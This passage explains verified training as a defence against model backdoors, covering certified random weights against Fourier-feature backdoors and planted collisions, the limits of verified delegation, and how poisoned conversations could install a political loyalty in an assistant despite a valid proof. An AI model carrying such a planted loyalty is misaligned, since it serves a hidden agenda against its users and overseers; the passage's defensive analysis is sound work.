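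With certified random numbers, the planter can't control the weights in the first layer. This would block both the Fourier-feature backdoor and the planted collisions of Bogdanov and colleagues. The main drawback is that producing the proof takes the supplier considerably more work than training the model. Goldwasser and colleagues hoped in 2022 that the technology would mature.

They saw a more serious limitation in that verified delegation suits only customers who can specify the data and the training procedure and just lack computing power. A customer who also relies on the supplier's expertise has no specification to check the work against.

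For the same reason, verified training would not stop a loyalty that comes from the data. If the agreed data set contains conversations in which the assistant encourages a politician's extreme supporters, correct training on that data will install the loyalty, and the proof will be valid. The proof would still help an investigator because it ties the finished model to one data set, so a supplier could not train on poisoned conversations and later hand over a clean file.
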